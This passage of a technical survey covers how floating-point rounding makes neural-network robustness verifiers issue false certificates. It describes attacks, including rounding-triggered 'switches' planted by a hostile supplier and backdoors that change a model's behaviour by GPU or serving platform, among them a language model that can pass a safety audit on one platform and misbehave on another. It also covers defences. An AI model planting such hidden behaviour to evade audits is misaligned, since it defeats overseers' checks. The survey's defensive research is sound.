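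Another objection is that the certificate is for a dimmed image rather than the original photograph. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) points out that the misclassified image lies outside the original's certified region. Its own attack keeps the test image unchanged and adjusts the radius instead. The attack moves a copy of the image towards the decision boundary in steps of 10^−5 until the class changes, measures the distance travelled, and runs the verifier with exactly that distance as the radius. Any certificate the verifier then issues is false, because the copy is misclassified and lies within that radius.

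On an ordinary MNIST network with 96.73% accuracy, they found such images for 9,671 test images, and an MILP verifier certified 1,531 of them (15.8%). But they computed the Euclidean distance in ordinary floating point, which can round down, so the misclassified image may lie slightly outside the region. They tested the effect of this only on linear classifiers that tell two digits apart. The highest success rate among 45 classifiers was 23.24% with the computed distance, but it fell to 0.16% when they required an upper bound on the true distance to fit inside the radius. The 15.8% is therefore weak evidence about rounding in the network itself. Jia and Rinard's result does not have this problem, because they limit the largest change to any pixel and checked that limit in both float32 and float64.

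### Do loose bounds absorb the rounding?

An incomplete verifier underestimates the smallest margin, so it usually fails to certify borderline images. If the true smallest margin is 10^−7, a lower bound that is even 0.001 too low is negative. Jia and Rinard ran CROWN, the bound-propagation method from which alpha-beta-CROWN developed, on their MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals and none of the dimmed versions, whereas MIPVerify certified every image in both sets.

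This protection is accidental, and its size depends on the network. Jin and colleagues also attacked β-CROWN, a later version, on a tiny classifier that distinguishes two digits, which they had trained with only positive weights in its hidden layers. Pixels are never negative, so every ReLU stays active and its linear bounds are exact. With no looseness in the bounds to offset the errors, β-CROWN certified 53 of 2,078 images at a radius that contained a misclassified image, though the distance was again computed in floating point.

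Murray asks the same question about a different kind of incomplete verifier, the formally verified one from the opening example. It certifies an image x if, for every competing class,

margin(x) > L × ε,

where L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. The verifier uses one L for the whole input space, which overestimates the change in most places, so the margin of a certified image seldom falls by as much as the test allows. And since the verifier computes in exact fractions, a false certificate can only come from rounding in the network.

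Murray's *continuous search* allows any float32 input as an image. Starting from a test image, it uses DeepFool, a standard attack, to cross the decision boundary, then bisects the line back towards the test image. It looks for two neighbouring points that the network classifies differently, where the verifier certifies the one nearer the test image at a radius equal to the distance between them. Finally, it moves the certified point outward to make the radius as large as possible. Murray tried this on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). He stopped after 30 counterexamples per network in each number format and rechecked every one in exact arithmetic.

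| Format in which the network runs | Unit roundoff u | Radii of the counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 4.9 × 10^−4 | 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3 |
| float32 | 6.0 × 10^−8 | 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6 |
| float64 | 1.1 × 10^−16 | 1 × 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |

In each format, the radii range from roughly one to fifty times the unit roundoff. This is because the overestimate in L × ε shrinks with ε, while the rounding error stays about the same size however close two images are, so at a small enough radius the rounding error is larger. Loose bounds therefore do not make the certificates sound for the deployed network, even if it is an ordinary one running in float64.

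However, the float32 radii are too small to matter for image files. Two different images with 8-bit pixels are at least 1/255 (about 0.004) apart, which is about 2,000 times the largest float32 radius in the table. Jia and Rinard's perturbations of 2 × 10^−7 also fall between the 8-bit levels. A specification that admits only whole pixel levels, like the one for the Raspberry Pi above, rules out all of these counterexamples. It would not help with inputs that arrive as arbitrary float32 numbers, such as sensor readings.

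Murray's *grid search* therefore tests whether another 8-bit image can refute the certificate of an unmodified test image at the standard radius, which is what a user would want to know. The radii were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. For each certified test image, the search ran a 200-step attack from five starting points. It rounded every intermediate image to the 8-bit grid, moved it back inside the radius if rounding had taken it out, and classified it in float32. The verifier certifies about 22,500 test images across the three networks, and the search refuted none of those certificates.

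An input x′ can refute the certificate for x only if the rounding errors in the margins at x and x′ together exceed the amount by which x passed the test plus the overestimate in L × ε. In these networks, the rounding errors are tiny and most images pass comfortably.

Finding no counterexample doesn't prove that none exists, but Murray settles most of the cases separately by computing a bound on the rounding error. In its tightest form, the bound proves that 99.9% of the MNIST certificates hold in float32, but only 71% of the CIFAR-10 certificates. The failed search is the only evidence that the other CIFAR-10 certificates hold.

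### Leaving a safety margin

If the only certificates that fail are borderline ones, a user might screen them out by verifying a slightly larger radius than the one they claim (Jia and Rinard's example is to verify 0.1 and claim 0.09999), or by requiring every margin to exceed a threshold such as 0.001.

There is a good case for requiring the computed margin to exceed a small threshold, such as 0.001. This takes almost no effort and works with any verifier. It would probably have stopped Jia and Rinard's attack, since all 82 successes began from an image whose computed margin was at most 3.2 × 10^−4. To get past a threshold of 0.001, an attacker would need a rounding error that large, which is about a thousand times the gap between float32 numbers near 10.

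The enlarged radius is the weaker version, because it helps only if the margin shrinks towards the edge of the region. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build test networks for which it does not. They pass each input through the function

t + max(a − x, 0) + max(x − b, 0),

which equals t for every x between a and b. If the whole region lies between those limits, all later layers receive the same values, and the margin is constant. Suppose it is 10^−7 and the flat part extends beyond 0.1. Verifying 0.1 instead of 0.09999 then adds no protection at all.

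A margin threshold avoids that problem but depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 1,024 multiplies every margin and every rounding error by 1,024, but leaves every predicted class unchanged, both in the real-number model and (barring overflow and subnormals) in floating point. A margin of 10^−6 becomes 0.001024 and passes the threshold, though the network is as fragile as before. Jia and Rinard warn that an adversary could scale the scores this way, but a choice of units made without any ill intent has the same effect.

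Their main objection is that an allowance guarantees nothing unless someone has derived it, because the gap between the radius an unsound verifier claims and the true one could be far larger. They also cite reports that MIPVerify returned NaN on networks with pruned weights, which no allowance accounts for. Jin and colleagues make the same objection to subtracting a constant from a certified radius. The error in the computed radius grows with the number of features and operations, and they show that a linear classifier can be constructed with misclassified inputs even within the radius minus 0.1. Their example of how large the error can get uses input values of 3.3 billion, far larger than pixel values, but a constant that works for pixels is not guaranteed to work for other data.

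*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives two sets of results, one with a tolerance of 10^−6 for checking counterexamples and one without, because the same counterexample can produce different outputs on different hardware. Ladner and colleagues explain that relaxing the constraints changes the problem. A property can be true as written and false once relaxed, so two verifiers could give opposite answers and both be marked correct.

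In 2026, the organizers therefore checked the input constraints exactly. If a counterexample violated the property only within a tolerance of 10^−4 on the outputs, they gave full points to the tool that produced it but did not penalize tools that had declared the property true. This is a sensible way to score a contest, but Ladner and colleagues say it can't define validity for borderline cases independently of the implementation.

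Murray's null result strengthens the practical case for an allowance. For three ordinarily trained float32 networks, the verifier's existing looseness was enough to make a serious search fail, and a deliberate allowance would add more. People have little reason to worry about rounding if they trained the network themselves, run it in float32 on 8-bit images and want reasonable confidence.

But the verifier gave these certificates without checking the rounding error they depend on. When Murray altered the weights as in the opening example, the rounding error grew by about six orders of magnitude, while the Lipschitz constants stayed the same and the margins barely changed. An allowance tuned on the ordinary networks would therefore not distinguish them from the altered ones. The number format also matters, since the radii in the continuous search were thousands of times larger in float16 than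 in float32. An allowance can support a guarantee only if it is computed from the weights, the input region and the deployed network's arithmetic.

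## Checking an untrusted network for behaviour that depends on rounding

The false certificates on ordinarily trained networks all came from inputs or radii at which the network was barely robust. But a supplier who chooses the weights can make rounding change the network's answers on ordinary images at ordinary radii. Jia and Rinard describe a realistic case in which an organisation runs a verifier to decide whether to accept someone else's network, and the supplier wants the network to pass even though it isn't robust.

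### A sum that works as a switch

The earlier sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 or 1 in float32, depending on the order of addition. More generally, w + 1 − w can lose its 1 whenever w is a large enough power of two for the number format (2^53 or more in float64). The error is tiny compared with w but as large as the correct result. If the later layers behave differently when the sum is 0 than when it is 1, rounding determines which of two unrelated functions the network computes. Each function can have large margins, so requiring every margin to exceed 0.001 does not rule out this behaviour.

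A supplier can exploit this with a network that keeps the 1 when the verifier rounds it away, which makes the certificate wrong even about the real-number model. The supplier can also build a network that rounds away the 1 when the verifier keeps it, and more careful arithmetic in the verifier does not fix this.

### Attacks on the verifier's arithmetic

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) attacked MIPVerify, the MILP-based verifier from the previous section. They assumed that the deployed program adds the 1 last and so gets the right answer. But MIPVerify's solver may rearrange the sum in ways the user can't see or control.

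Their basic network has one input between 0 and 1 and two classes, which are split at about one half. They used MIPVerify to check whether every input in the range has the same class as 0.75, which is false. They tried 17 values of w, from 2^54 to 2^70, each with 500 values of a second parameter, and three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK). All three solvers missed the other class at all 8,500 settings.

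The same component also worked inside an MNIST classifier. Slightly brightening one corner pixel made the network change its answer, and the allowed change of 0.1 per pixel was enough to trigger this for every test image. The true adversarial error, meaning the share of test images that have a misclassified image within the allowed change, was therefore 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the unmodified classifier.

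Zombori and colleagues also tried four other verifiers without tuning them, and call the results preliminary. ReluVal, which computes with intervals, caught the basic network at every setting they tried but couldn't process the MNIST classifier. The other three wrongly declared images safe on that classifier: Neurify did so for all 1,000 it processed, nnenum for 180 of 980, and RefinePoly for 33 of 980. Some of Neurify's bounds were infinite or NaN, so an ordinary bug may explain its result.

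RefinePoly's 33 errors are few, but they matter because RefinePoly builds on DeepPoly, which its developers describe as sound for floating-point operations. RefinePoly adds an MILP solver to DeepPoly. This suggests that careful rounding in one part of a verifier doesn't protect the result if another part uses ordinary floating point.

### Attacks on the deployed network's arithmetic

As the previous section showed, CROWN's loose bounds protected it from Jia and Rinard's borderline images, but they no longer do so when the attacker also designs the network. Verifiers often save time by merging two layers when every ReLU between them stays active. The two layers are then a single linear function, so the verifier can multiply their weight matrices in advance. The deployed program still applies the layers one at a time, so it rounds differently from the verifier.

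Jia and Rinard built a small network with two output scores to exploit this difference. One score is fixed at 10^−7. The other comes from a neuron whose input, in exact arithmetic, never rises above zero anywhere in the region, so its ReLU should always return 0 and the fixed score should always be larger. CROWN proved that all the earlier ReLUs stay active and that this neuron is never active, and it reported the network as robust. Jia and Rinard then searched for inputs at which rounding lifts the neuron's output above 10^−7, and found some for all five PyTorch convolution implementations they had tested before.

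A winning margin of 10^−7 would look suspicious, but the supplier can rescale the scores to enlarge it. Murray's altered networks, which include the MNIST network from the opening example and two others altered in the same way, have ordinary margins. The added constants are biases, which the verifier does not use when it computes Lipschitz constants.

| Network | Constant added | Certificates refuted | Share of all certificates |
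|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 million | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 370 | 7.9% |

Measuring accuracy is a poor way to detect this behaviour, because accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33% on the MNIST network and by less than two percentage points on the other two. Every refuted certificate is for an unmodified test image at the standard radius, and the misclassified image also has ordinary 8-bit pixels. Restricting inputs to whole pixel levels therefore doesn't help here, although it ruled out the counterexamples on Murray's unaltered networks. The counts are lower bounds, because the search could have missed counterexamples.

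In Murray's networks, the large constants add error to every score. Szász and colleagues instead built networks, including the earlier batch-size example, that detect their execution environment and change their behaviour accordingly. Depending on the network, changing the precision, library, device or batch size moves the accuracy between 98.11% and 0.11%.

All ten verifier configurations tested on these networks missed the network that responds to precision and the hardest of the networks that respond to summation order. Zombori and colleagues had anticipated the first of these failures. They warned that giving the verifier more precision than the network might stop their own attack but would allow the reverse attack, in which the network makes a rounding error that the verifier doesn't.

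Some of the configurations did catch the easier order-dependent networks. Outward rounding can make this happen by widening a bound until it happens to include the hidden value. Take w = 2^24 again, with a float32 network that may compute either 0 or 1. An interval verifier gets the following bounds:

| Verifier's precision and order | Bounds on the sum | Covers both 0 and 1? |
|---|---|---|
| float32, (w + 1) − w | 0 to 2 | Yes |
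| float32, (w − w) + 1 | 1 to 1 | No |
| float64, either order | 1 to 1 | No |

In the top row, the verifier rounds w + 1 down to w for the lower bound and up to w + 2 for the upper. Those bounds are too wide to prove anything about the switch, so it withholds the certificate. In the other rows, the verifier does no rounding and gets a tight, correct bound on the real-number sum. It catches the switch only if its own order of addition and precision lose the 1, and a supplier who knows how the verifier works can choose a sum for which they don't.

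### Changing the weights before approval

A switch of this kind relies on two huge terms cancelling exactly, so a tiny change to either one breaks it. As a defence, Zombori and colleagues propose multiplying every weight by a random factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε (here ε is the size of the noise, not the perturbation radius). With w = 2^54 and ε = 10^−9, the two terms differ by on the order of ten million, so the 1 is negligible.

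The difference is about equally likely to be positive or negative. If it is negative, the ReLU always returns 0 and the planted behaviour cannot occur. If it is positive, the behaviour remains but no longer depends on a rounding error, so the verifier can detect it. MIPVerify with Gurobi detected the behaviour in every basic network whose switch still worked after the change.

At ε = 10^−9, the change left the MNIST classifier's accuracy at 98.11%, with or without the planted component. It also left MIPVerify's verdict on the clean version the same for every test image. When Zombori and colleagues verified a changed version whose switch still worked, MIPVerify found the planted behaviour for 98.3% of the test images at ε = 10^−9, 91.03% at 10^−6 and 75.85% at 10^−3. Any of these figures would be enough to reject the network, since the normal error is 4.38%, but MIPVerify would still falsely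 certify some individual images.

About half of random changes disable the switch. The verifier then finds nothing wrong, even though the original network still has a working switch. A reviewer who wants to approve the original must therefore repeat the test. The chance that ten independent changes all disable the switch is about 1 in 1,000. The better alternative, which Zombori and colleagues also suggest, is to approve and deploy the changed network, so that a disabled switch stays disabled.

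This defence was designed for one attack. The noise must be large enough for ε × w to be far above 1, but small enough not to change the network's normal behaviour. The experiments used float64, but in float32 a change of one part in a billion has no effect, because the weight rounds back to its old value. The noise also would not repair Murray's networks, whose hidden values would still be around a million and cause large rounding errors. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

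More recent work tests similar defences on larger models that have no conspicuous huge weights. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, altered trained ImageNet classifiers so that a chosen image gets different classes on different GPUs. Their results for four defences vary widely:

- **Noise on the input** works only above about a thousand times the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. For a float32 value just below 1 this is about 0.00006, far less than one 8-bit pixel level.
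- **A different batch size** is unreliable. Depending on the model and the GPUs, the attack's success stayed near 100%, or fell to about 50%, 20% or nearly zero.
- **Mixed precision**, which runs part of a float32 model in a smaller format, left the attack working in roughly 10% to 25% of cases.
- **Fine-tuning** the model on clean data for a single step left it working in 6% of cases for one architecture and in under 0.4% for the other two.

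Möller and colleagues recommend changing the model, because their attack often survives incidental changes in how the model is run. However, they didn't design the attack to survive fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning would work against a supplier who had prepared for it.

Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *FloatDoor*, found that a language model can also be made to behave differently on different serving platforms, so the results of a safety audit on one platform may not hold on another. In a test on two platforms, the planted behaviour appeared as intended on both 100% of the time. Running the model in float32 cut this to below 1%, and so did setting the smallest 10% of the weights to zero. Each change moved the model's scores on two standard benchmarks by less than one percentage point.

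Random noise on the weights was less effective. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0003 left the behaviour in place on 65% of prompts, and raising it to 0.001 reduced this to below 12%. At 0.01 the behaviour fell to chance level, but the model's general abilities collapsed too. Loose and colleagues did not test these defences against a supplier who plans for them.

Float32 worked against this attack on a language model, but it isn't a reliable defence. Möller and colleagues prepared their image classifiers for float32 and succeeded in over 94% of attempts on almost every pair of GPUs. Higher precision probably helped against the language-model attack because it changed the arithmetic that the attack relied on, but a supplier who expects float32 can prepare an attack for it.

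A certificate covers one particular set of weights, so the reviewer should make all these changes before verification and then deploy exactly the version that was verified.

### What a reviewer can check

Inspecting the sums in a network is better than looking for huge weights. Zombori and colleagues showed that a supplier can make the weights look ordinary, but the large terms of their switch must still be added in one sum. To estimate the size of one rounding error in a neuron's sum, the reviewer can add up the absolute values of all its terms, including the bias, and multiply the total by the unit roundoff u.

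A reviewer can estimate the scale of the rounding error in a float32 sum by multiplying the sum of the terms' absolute values by 2^-24. For w + 1 − w with w = 2^24, this estimate is about 2, twice the correct value of the sum. For an ordinary neuron with 784 inputs between 0 and 1 and weights of about 0.05, it is about 0.000002. The reviewer should bound the terms over the whole input region, since large terms might not appear on test images.

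This check would flag Zombori's switch and Murray's hidden values of around a million. It would miss networks whose behaviour can be changed by ordinary rounding errors alone. For example, Möller and colleagues move the decision boundary very close to a chosen image, and Jia and Rinard's network has ordinary random weights and an extremely small winning margin. It is also not obvious how large a sum must be to count as suspicious, since a harmless network may contain some cancellation.

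A reviewer who runs the network in several environments will notice a fall in accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%, but only if one of those environments causes it. The test should therefore include the exact hardware, library, precision and batch size used in deployment, as well as the reviewer's own machine.

Comparing accuracy alone would miss Murray's networks, but comparing float32 scores with float64 scores should expose them, because the added constants would make the two differ far more than in an ordinary network. Even this comparison covers only the inputs that the reviewer tries. The networks that Möller and colleagues altered kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, because the attack affects only the inputs that the supplier chose. A correct verifier would not certify any useful radius around such an input, but the reviewer doesn't know which inputs to submit.

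An adversarial search extends the test to inputs outside the test set. On Zombori's MNIST network, one standard attack succeeded for more than 30% of images and another for more than 90%, although MIPVerify had missed the behaviour completely. But when the trigger required a combination of several pixels, both attacks succeeded for fewer than 3% of images, the same as on the clean network. If the supplier may be hostile, a failed search is therefore only weak evidence that the network has no such behaviour.

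Yao and colleagues' system checks each operation against a tolerance and can trace a disputed result to a single operation. This helps establish whether a provider ran the approved network, but not whether that network is safe. For example, when w is large enough, both 0 and 1 are within the worst-case rounding error of w + 1 − w, so a check based on that bound has to accept either result.

The strongest check is to require a bound on the rounding error, because this does not depend on recognising the attack. Murray's new certifier computes the largest rounding error the network could make anywhere in the region, and issues a certificate only if the margin is large enough to absorb it. It rejected all 598 refuted certificates in the table above, and certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii.

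The bound on each weighted sum holds for every order in which the program might add the products, so it also covers a switch that depends on that order. However, the bound assumes a known number format and a direct sum of products, so it doesn't automatically apply to Winograd convolution.

Some unaltered networks also lose certificates. For the unaltered MNIST network, the share of certified images falls only from 95.74% to 95.50%, but for CIFAR-10 it falls from 46.12% to 18.90%. In float16, the certifier can't certify any images for any of the networks Murray tested. A reviewer therefore can't treat a missing certificate as evidence of tampering.

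Jia and Rinard suggest requiring coarser arithmetic so that the rounding error can be removed, instead of bounding its effect on the margin. If all inputs to a layer are multiples of s0 and all its weights are multiples of s1, the exact sum of their products is a multiple of s0 × s1. For example, if s0 and s1 are both 1/32, the exact sum is a multiple of 1/1024. If the implementation's error is always below 1/2048, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/1024 recovers the exact value, whatever the order of addition.

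The reviewer still has to prove the limit on the rounding error, and a network with huge terms that cancel would fail at that step. Quantizing the weights also produces a different network, and a supplier can plant behaviour that appears only after quantization, so the reviewer must verify the version that will run.

The last two checks both depend on the verifier calculating its error bound correctly. A hostile supplier can attack that calculation too, as Zombori and colleagues attacked the arithmetic of MIPVerify's solvers.

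## Making the verifier's own arithmetic sound

Rounding in the verifier's own calculations can make a certificate false even for the real-number model. The error can arise in the optimization solvers that many verifiers call or in a formula that turns a margin into a certified radius.

### Constraints that hold only approximately

Linear and mixed-integer solvers round their calculations, so they can rarely satisfy a constraint exactly. They accept any solution that violates each constraint by less than a *feasibility tolerance*. Gurobi, a commercial solver that several leading verifiers use, allows a violation of up to 10^−6 in a linear constraint by default, and an integer variable can differ from an integer by up to 10^−5.

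Suppose a MILP encodes a ReLU whose input a lies between −1,000 and 1,000. If a = −1, the output y should be 0, and the encoding enforces this with y ≤ 1,000·d and d = 0. But the solver accepts d = 0.00001 as a whole number, which allows y = 0.01. If the next layer multiplies y by −100, the margin falls by 1, and a network whose true margin is 0.5 appears to have a counterexample with a margin of −0.5.

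Anyone can expose this kind of error by running the network on the supposed counterexample. It also can't cause a false certificate by itself, because loosening the constraints only adds solutions, which can only lower the smallest margin.

False certificates can arise because the solver finds the minimum only approximately. It stops when no change to a variable would lower the objective faster than an *optimality tolerance*, which is also 10^−6 in Gurobi. Suppose the margin is

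t − 0.5 − 0.0000005x, with t ≥ 1 and x between 0 and 2,000,000.

At t = 1 and x = 0 the margin is 0.5. Raising x lowers the margin by only 5 × 10^−7 per unit, so a solver may stop at x = 0 and report 0.5 as the minimum. The true minimum is −0.5, at x = 2,000,000. A real solver would probably avoid this mistake by rescaling x, but many less obvious mistakes are possible in a large network. Hidden values of about a million do occur, for example in Murray's altered networks.

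### Certified radii that are too large

Some certifiers return a radius directly. For a linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x + b, the distance from x to the decision boundary is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Because this formula has no slack, the certificate is false whenever the computed R is too large. Jin and colleagues tested this on random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs, 10,000 for each number of inputs. Their search steps a distance R towards the boundary and then tries neighbouring floating-point perturbations. As the number of inputs grew, the search's success rate levelled off at around 50% when they measured the perturbation's length in ordinary floating point. It was around 5% when they required an upper bound on the true length to fit within R. The 5% figure is better evidence because the higher one includes errors in measuring the perturbation.

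Jin and colleagues also attacked *randomized smoothing*, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them and predicts the most common class. If the classifier returns that class with probability at least p under normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the certified radius is σ·Φ^−1(p), where Φ^−1 is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The method estimates p from a sample, so it has a small chance of error, which they set to 0.1%. Their attack succeeded for up to 21.11% of MNIST images, though they again measured distances in ordinary floating point.

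Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give an example in which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point, although a point at distance 0.8 is misclassified. The problem comes from the noise, which the theory assumes makes nearby inputs hard to tell apart. In floating point, the program rounds the sum of the input and the noise, and the possible results depend on the input. A classifier that responds to the lowest bits can therefore tell the inputs apart. Evaluating the radius formula more carefully would not help, because p describes the wrong distribution.

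Their solution applies to inputs on a fixed grid, such as 8-bit pixels, and assumes only a source of fair coin flips. It runs at nearly the same speed as ordinary smoothing and gave very similar certificates for the image classifiers they tested.

### Rounding outward

The least demanding general remedy is to do the verifier's whole calculation in intervals rounded outward. Jin and colleagues prove that this repairs any radius formula correct over the real numbers, provided that each operation in it has a sound interval version. The certifier then reports the lower end of the final interval as the radius. When they did this for the random linear classifiers, the attack's success rate fell to 0% for every number of inputs.

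PyRAT applies the same idea to whole networks. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) explains that the tool's floating-point soundness is with respect to real arithmetic. It accounts for rounding in the verifier but not in the deployed network.

The lower bound of a weighted sum combines the lower bounds of the inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of those with negative weights. For instance, if x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, the lower bound of 2·x1 − 3·x2 is 2·0 − 3·1 = −3. PyRAT splits each weight matrix into its positive and negative parts so it can calculate these bounds with ordinary matrix products. In its sound mode, it also chooses the most pessimistic rounding for each operation.

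In float64, outward rounding loosens the bounds very little. For a neuron with 784 inputs between 0 and 1 and weights of about 0.05, each bound moves by less than 10^−11. The effect on speed is larger, because PyRAT's sound mode runs only on a CPU, and users can turn it off for faster analysis. The PyRAT team used a CPU-only machine in the 2025 competition but one with a GPU in 2026, so its 2026 results may not have been computed in sound mode.

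Outward rounding alone doesn't protect a verifier such as RefinePoly, which also relies on an ordinary solver.

### Safe bounds from an approximate solution

Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe Bounds in Linear and Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, showed how to get a rigorous bound from a solver without trusting its arithmetic. Write the linear problem as

minimize c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and l ≤ x ≤ u.

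Besides its solution x, the solver returns a multiplier y_i ≥ 0 for each row of Ax ≥ b. These multipliers, called the *dual solution*, are weights for adding up the constraints to obtain a lower bound on c·x. If the solver were exact, y·b plus the contribution of the variables' limits would equal the minimum. Since it isn't, define the leftover r = c − Aᵀy. Then every x that satisfies the constraints also satisfies

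c·x = y·(Ax) + r·x ≥ y·b + Σ min(r_i·l_i, r_i·u_i).

The equality follows from the definition of r. The inequality holds because Ax ≥ b, no multiplier is negative, and each x_i lies between l_i and u_i. The bound is valid even if y is not optimal, though a poor y makes it weak. The verifier only has to set any slightly negative multipliers to zero and evaluate the right-hand side with outward rounding.

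In the earlier example, the solver gives the constraint t ≥ 1 a multiplier of 1. This leaves r = 0 for t and r = −0.0000005 for x. The safe bound is 1 − 0.5 − 0.0000005 × 2,000,000 = −0.5, so the verifier withholds the certificate.

The correction takes roughly one matrix-vector product per linear problem, far less work than solving it. It needs finite limits on every variable whose leftover isn't zero. Network verifiers normally have these limits because they first calculate a range for each neuron, but those ranges must also be sound.

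Mixed-integer problems are harder to protect because the solver discards many branches during its search, and each discarded branch needs its own safe bound. Any constraints the solver adds to speed up the search must also be valid in exact arithmetic. Users can't easily add these checks to a closed commercial solver. A verifier that does its own branching and uses the solver only for linear problems can apply the correction itself.

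### Solving in exact fractions

A program can avoid rounding by storing each number as a ratio of two whole numbers of unlimited length. But these whole numbers get longer as the calculation goes on, so each operation takes more time.

Exact linear solvers save computation by doing most of the search in floating point. The solution to a linear problem depends on which constraints hold with equality, and an approximate search usually identifies the right ones. QSopt_ex, a solver by Applegate, Cook, Dash and Espinoza (2007), then recomputes the solution from those constraints in exact fractions and checks that it is optimal. If the check fails, the solver continues the search at higher precision. For a mixed-integer problem, an exact solver also has to justify every branch it discards, so the extra work grows with the size of the search.

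### Proofs that a second program checks

A verifier can also record a proof as it searches, so that users need to trust only a small program that checks the proof. Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz (2022) added this to Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*.

The proofs use the inequality from the previous remedy. If c = 0, the left-hand side is 0 for every x. If the right-hand side is positive, the inequality is then false, so no x can satisfy the constraints. A list of multipliers is therefore enough to prove that a branch contains no counterexample.

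For example, suppose that y is the ReLU of x and the margin is 2y − x + 0.1. A counterexample must have 2y − x + 0.1 ≤ 0. The proof splits into the two cases of the ReLU:

- **Active (y = x and x ≥ 0):** the margin is x + 0.1. Adding −x ≤ 0 to x + 0.1 ≤ 0 gives 0.1 ≤ 0, which is impossible.
- **Inactive (y = 0 and x ≤ 0):** the margin is −x + 0.1. Adding x ≤ 0 to −x + 0.1 ≤ 0 again gives 0.1 ≤ 0.

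The full proof is a tree with a case split at each fork and a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that the splits cover every case and that each list produces a contradiction. Marabou also narrows the neurons' ranges as it searches, and these steps need their own multipliers. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the multipliers. If a mistake in the search produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it.

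The checker's own arithmetic could still be unsound. The first checker for Marabou's proofs was an ordinary C++ program. Desmartin and colleagues (2025) wrote another in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved it correct in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*.

Proof checking is the best of these remedies for someone who has to judge another person's certificate, because it doesn't require trust in the verifier. Its main drawback is that the proof grows with the number of branches, which can be very large for difficult problems.

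### A certifier with formally verified code

One can also prove once that the certifier's code is correct, instead of checking each answer. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) does this for the certifier in the opening example, whose 24 false certificates came from rounding in the network rather than in the certifier.

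They began by examining an earlier certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), which uses the same test, margin > L × ε. They found three ways to make it issue false certificates:

- **A bug in the code that computes L.** They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the real-number model unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of MNIST test images were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial images within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.
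- **A bug in the final test.** The certifier accepted any output in which all the scores were equal, at any radius. An attacker can search for an input that makes every score zero.
- **Rounding.** When the weights were tiny, the computed L was 0, and the test then passed at any radius.

Outward rounding would have prevented only the third problem, whereas a proof about the code rules out all three.

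The method was also flawed because it could underestimate L, which makes the test too easy to pass. L depends on each weight matrix's *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Leino and colleagues estimated this norm by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix to a trial vector and measures how much the vector grows. The trial vector may grow by less than the spectral norm but never by more, so the estimate may be too low.

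Tobler and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on each norm. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the certifier can multiply together the norms of all the layers before the last. For classes i and j, L is this product times the length of the difference between their rows in the last weight matrix. The certifier calculates these values once per network and reuses them for every image.

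The verifier is written in Dafny, a language with a tool for checking code against a formal specification. The specification allows the answer "Certified" only if every input that produces the given scores is robust at the given radius. Dafny's real numbers compile to exact fractions. Square roots often can't be written as fractions, so the program uses fractions slightly larger than the true roots.

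### Bounding spectral norms quickly

This certifier bounds spectral norms by *Gram iteration*, which starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, but on its own it is a loose bound. In Murray's networks, simple formulas of this kind overestimate each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. Multiplying these errors over all the layers gives a factor of between 10^4 and 10^10, and with bounds this loose the certifier could not certify anything.

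Gram iteration improves the bound by replacing the matrix A with AᵀA, whose spectral norm is exactly the square of A's. After n steps, the program takes the Frobenius norm and then takes the square root n times. For a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the spectral norm is 2 and the Frobenius norm is √5, about 2.236. One step gives the entries 4 and 1 and a bound of about 2.031. A second step gives 16 and 1 and a bound of about 2.001, and further steps bring the bound closer to 2 from above.

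With exact fractions, each step roughly doubles the length of the entries. A float32 weight has 24 significant bits, so after 12 steps the entries would be almost 100,000 bits long. Tobler and colleagues shorten the entries after each step and add the resulting error to the bound. The calculation still takes tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, which has 3,072 inputs.

Murray moves the expensive matrix product into float64 and keeps track of the rounding error. Each step works as follows:

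1. Compute AᵀA in float64 and check that every entry is finite. Call the result N. A standard formula gives a number ξ that is at least as large as the Frobenius norm of the error N − AᵀA.
2. Divide N by a scale factor c to prevent overflow, and round the result to a float64 matrix A′. Let t be an upper bound on the error from this rounding.
3. Continue with A′. Once the later steps have produced an upper bound s on the norm of A′, the norm of A is at most √(c(s + t) + ξ).

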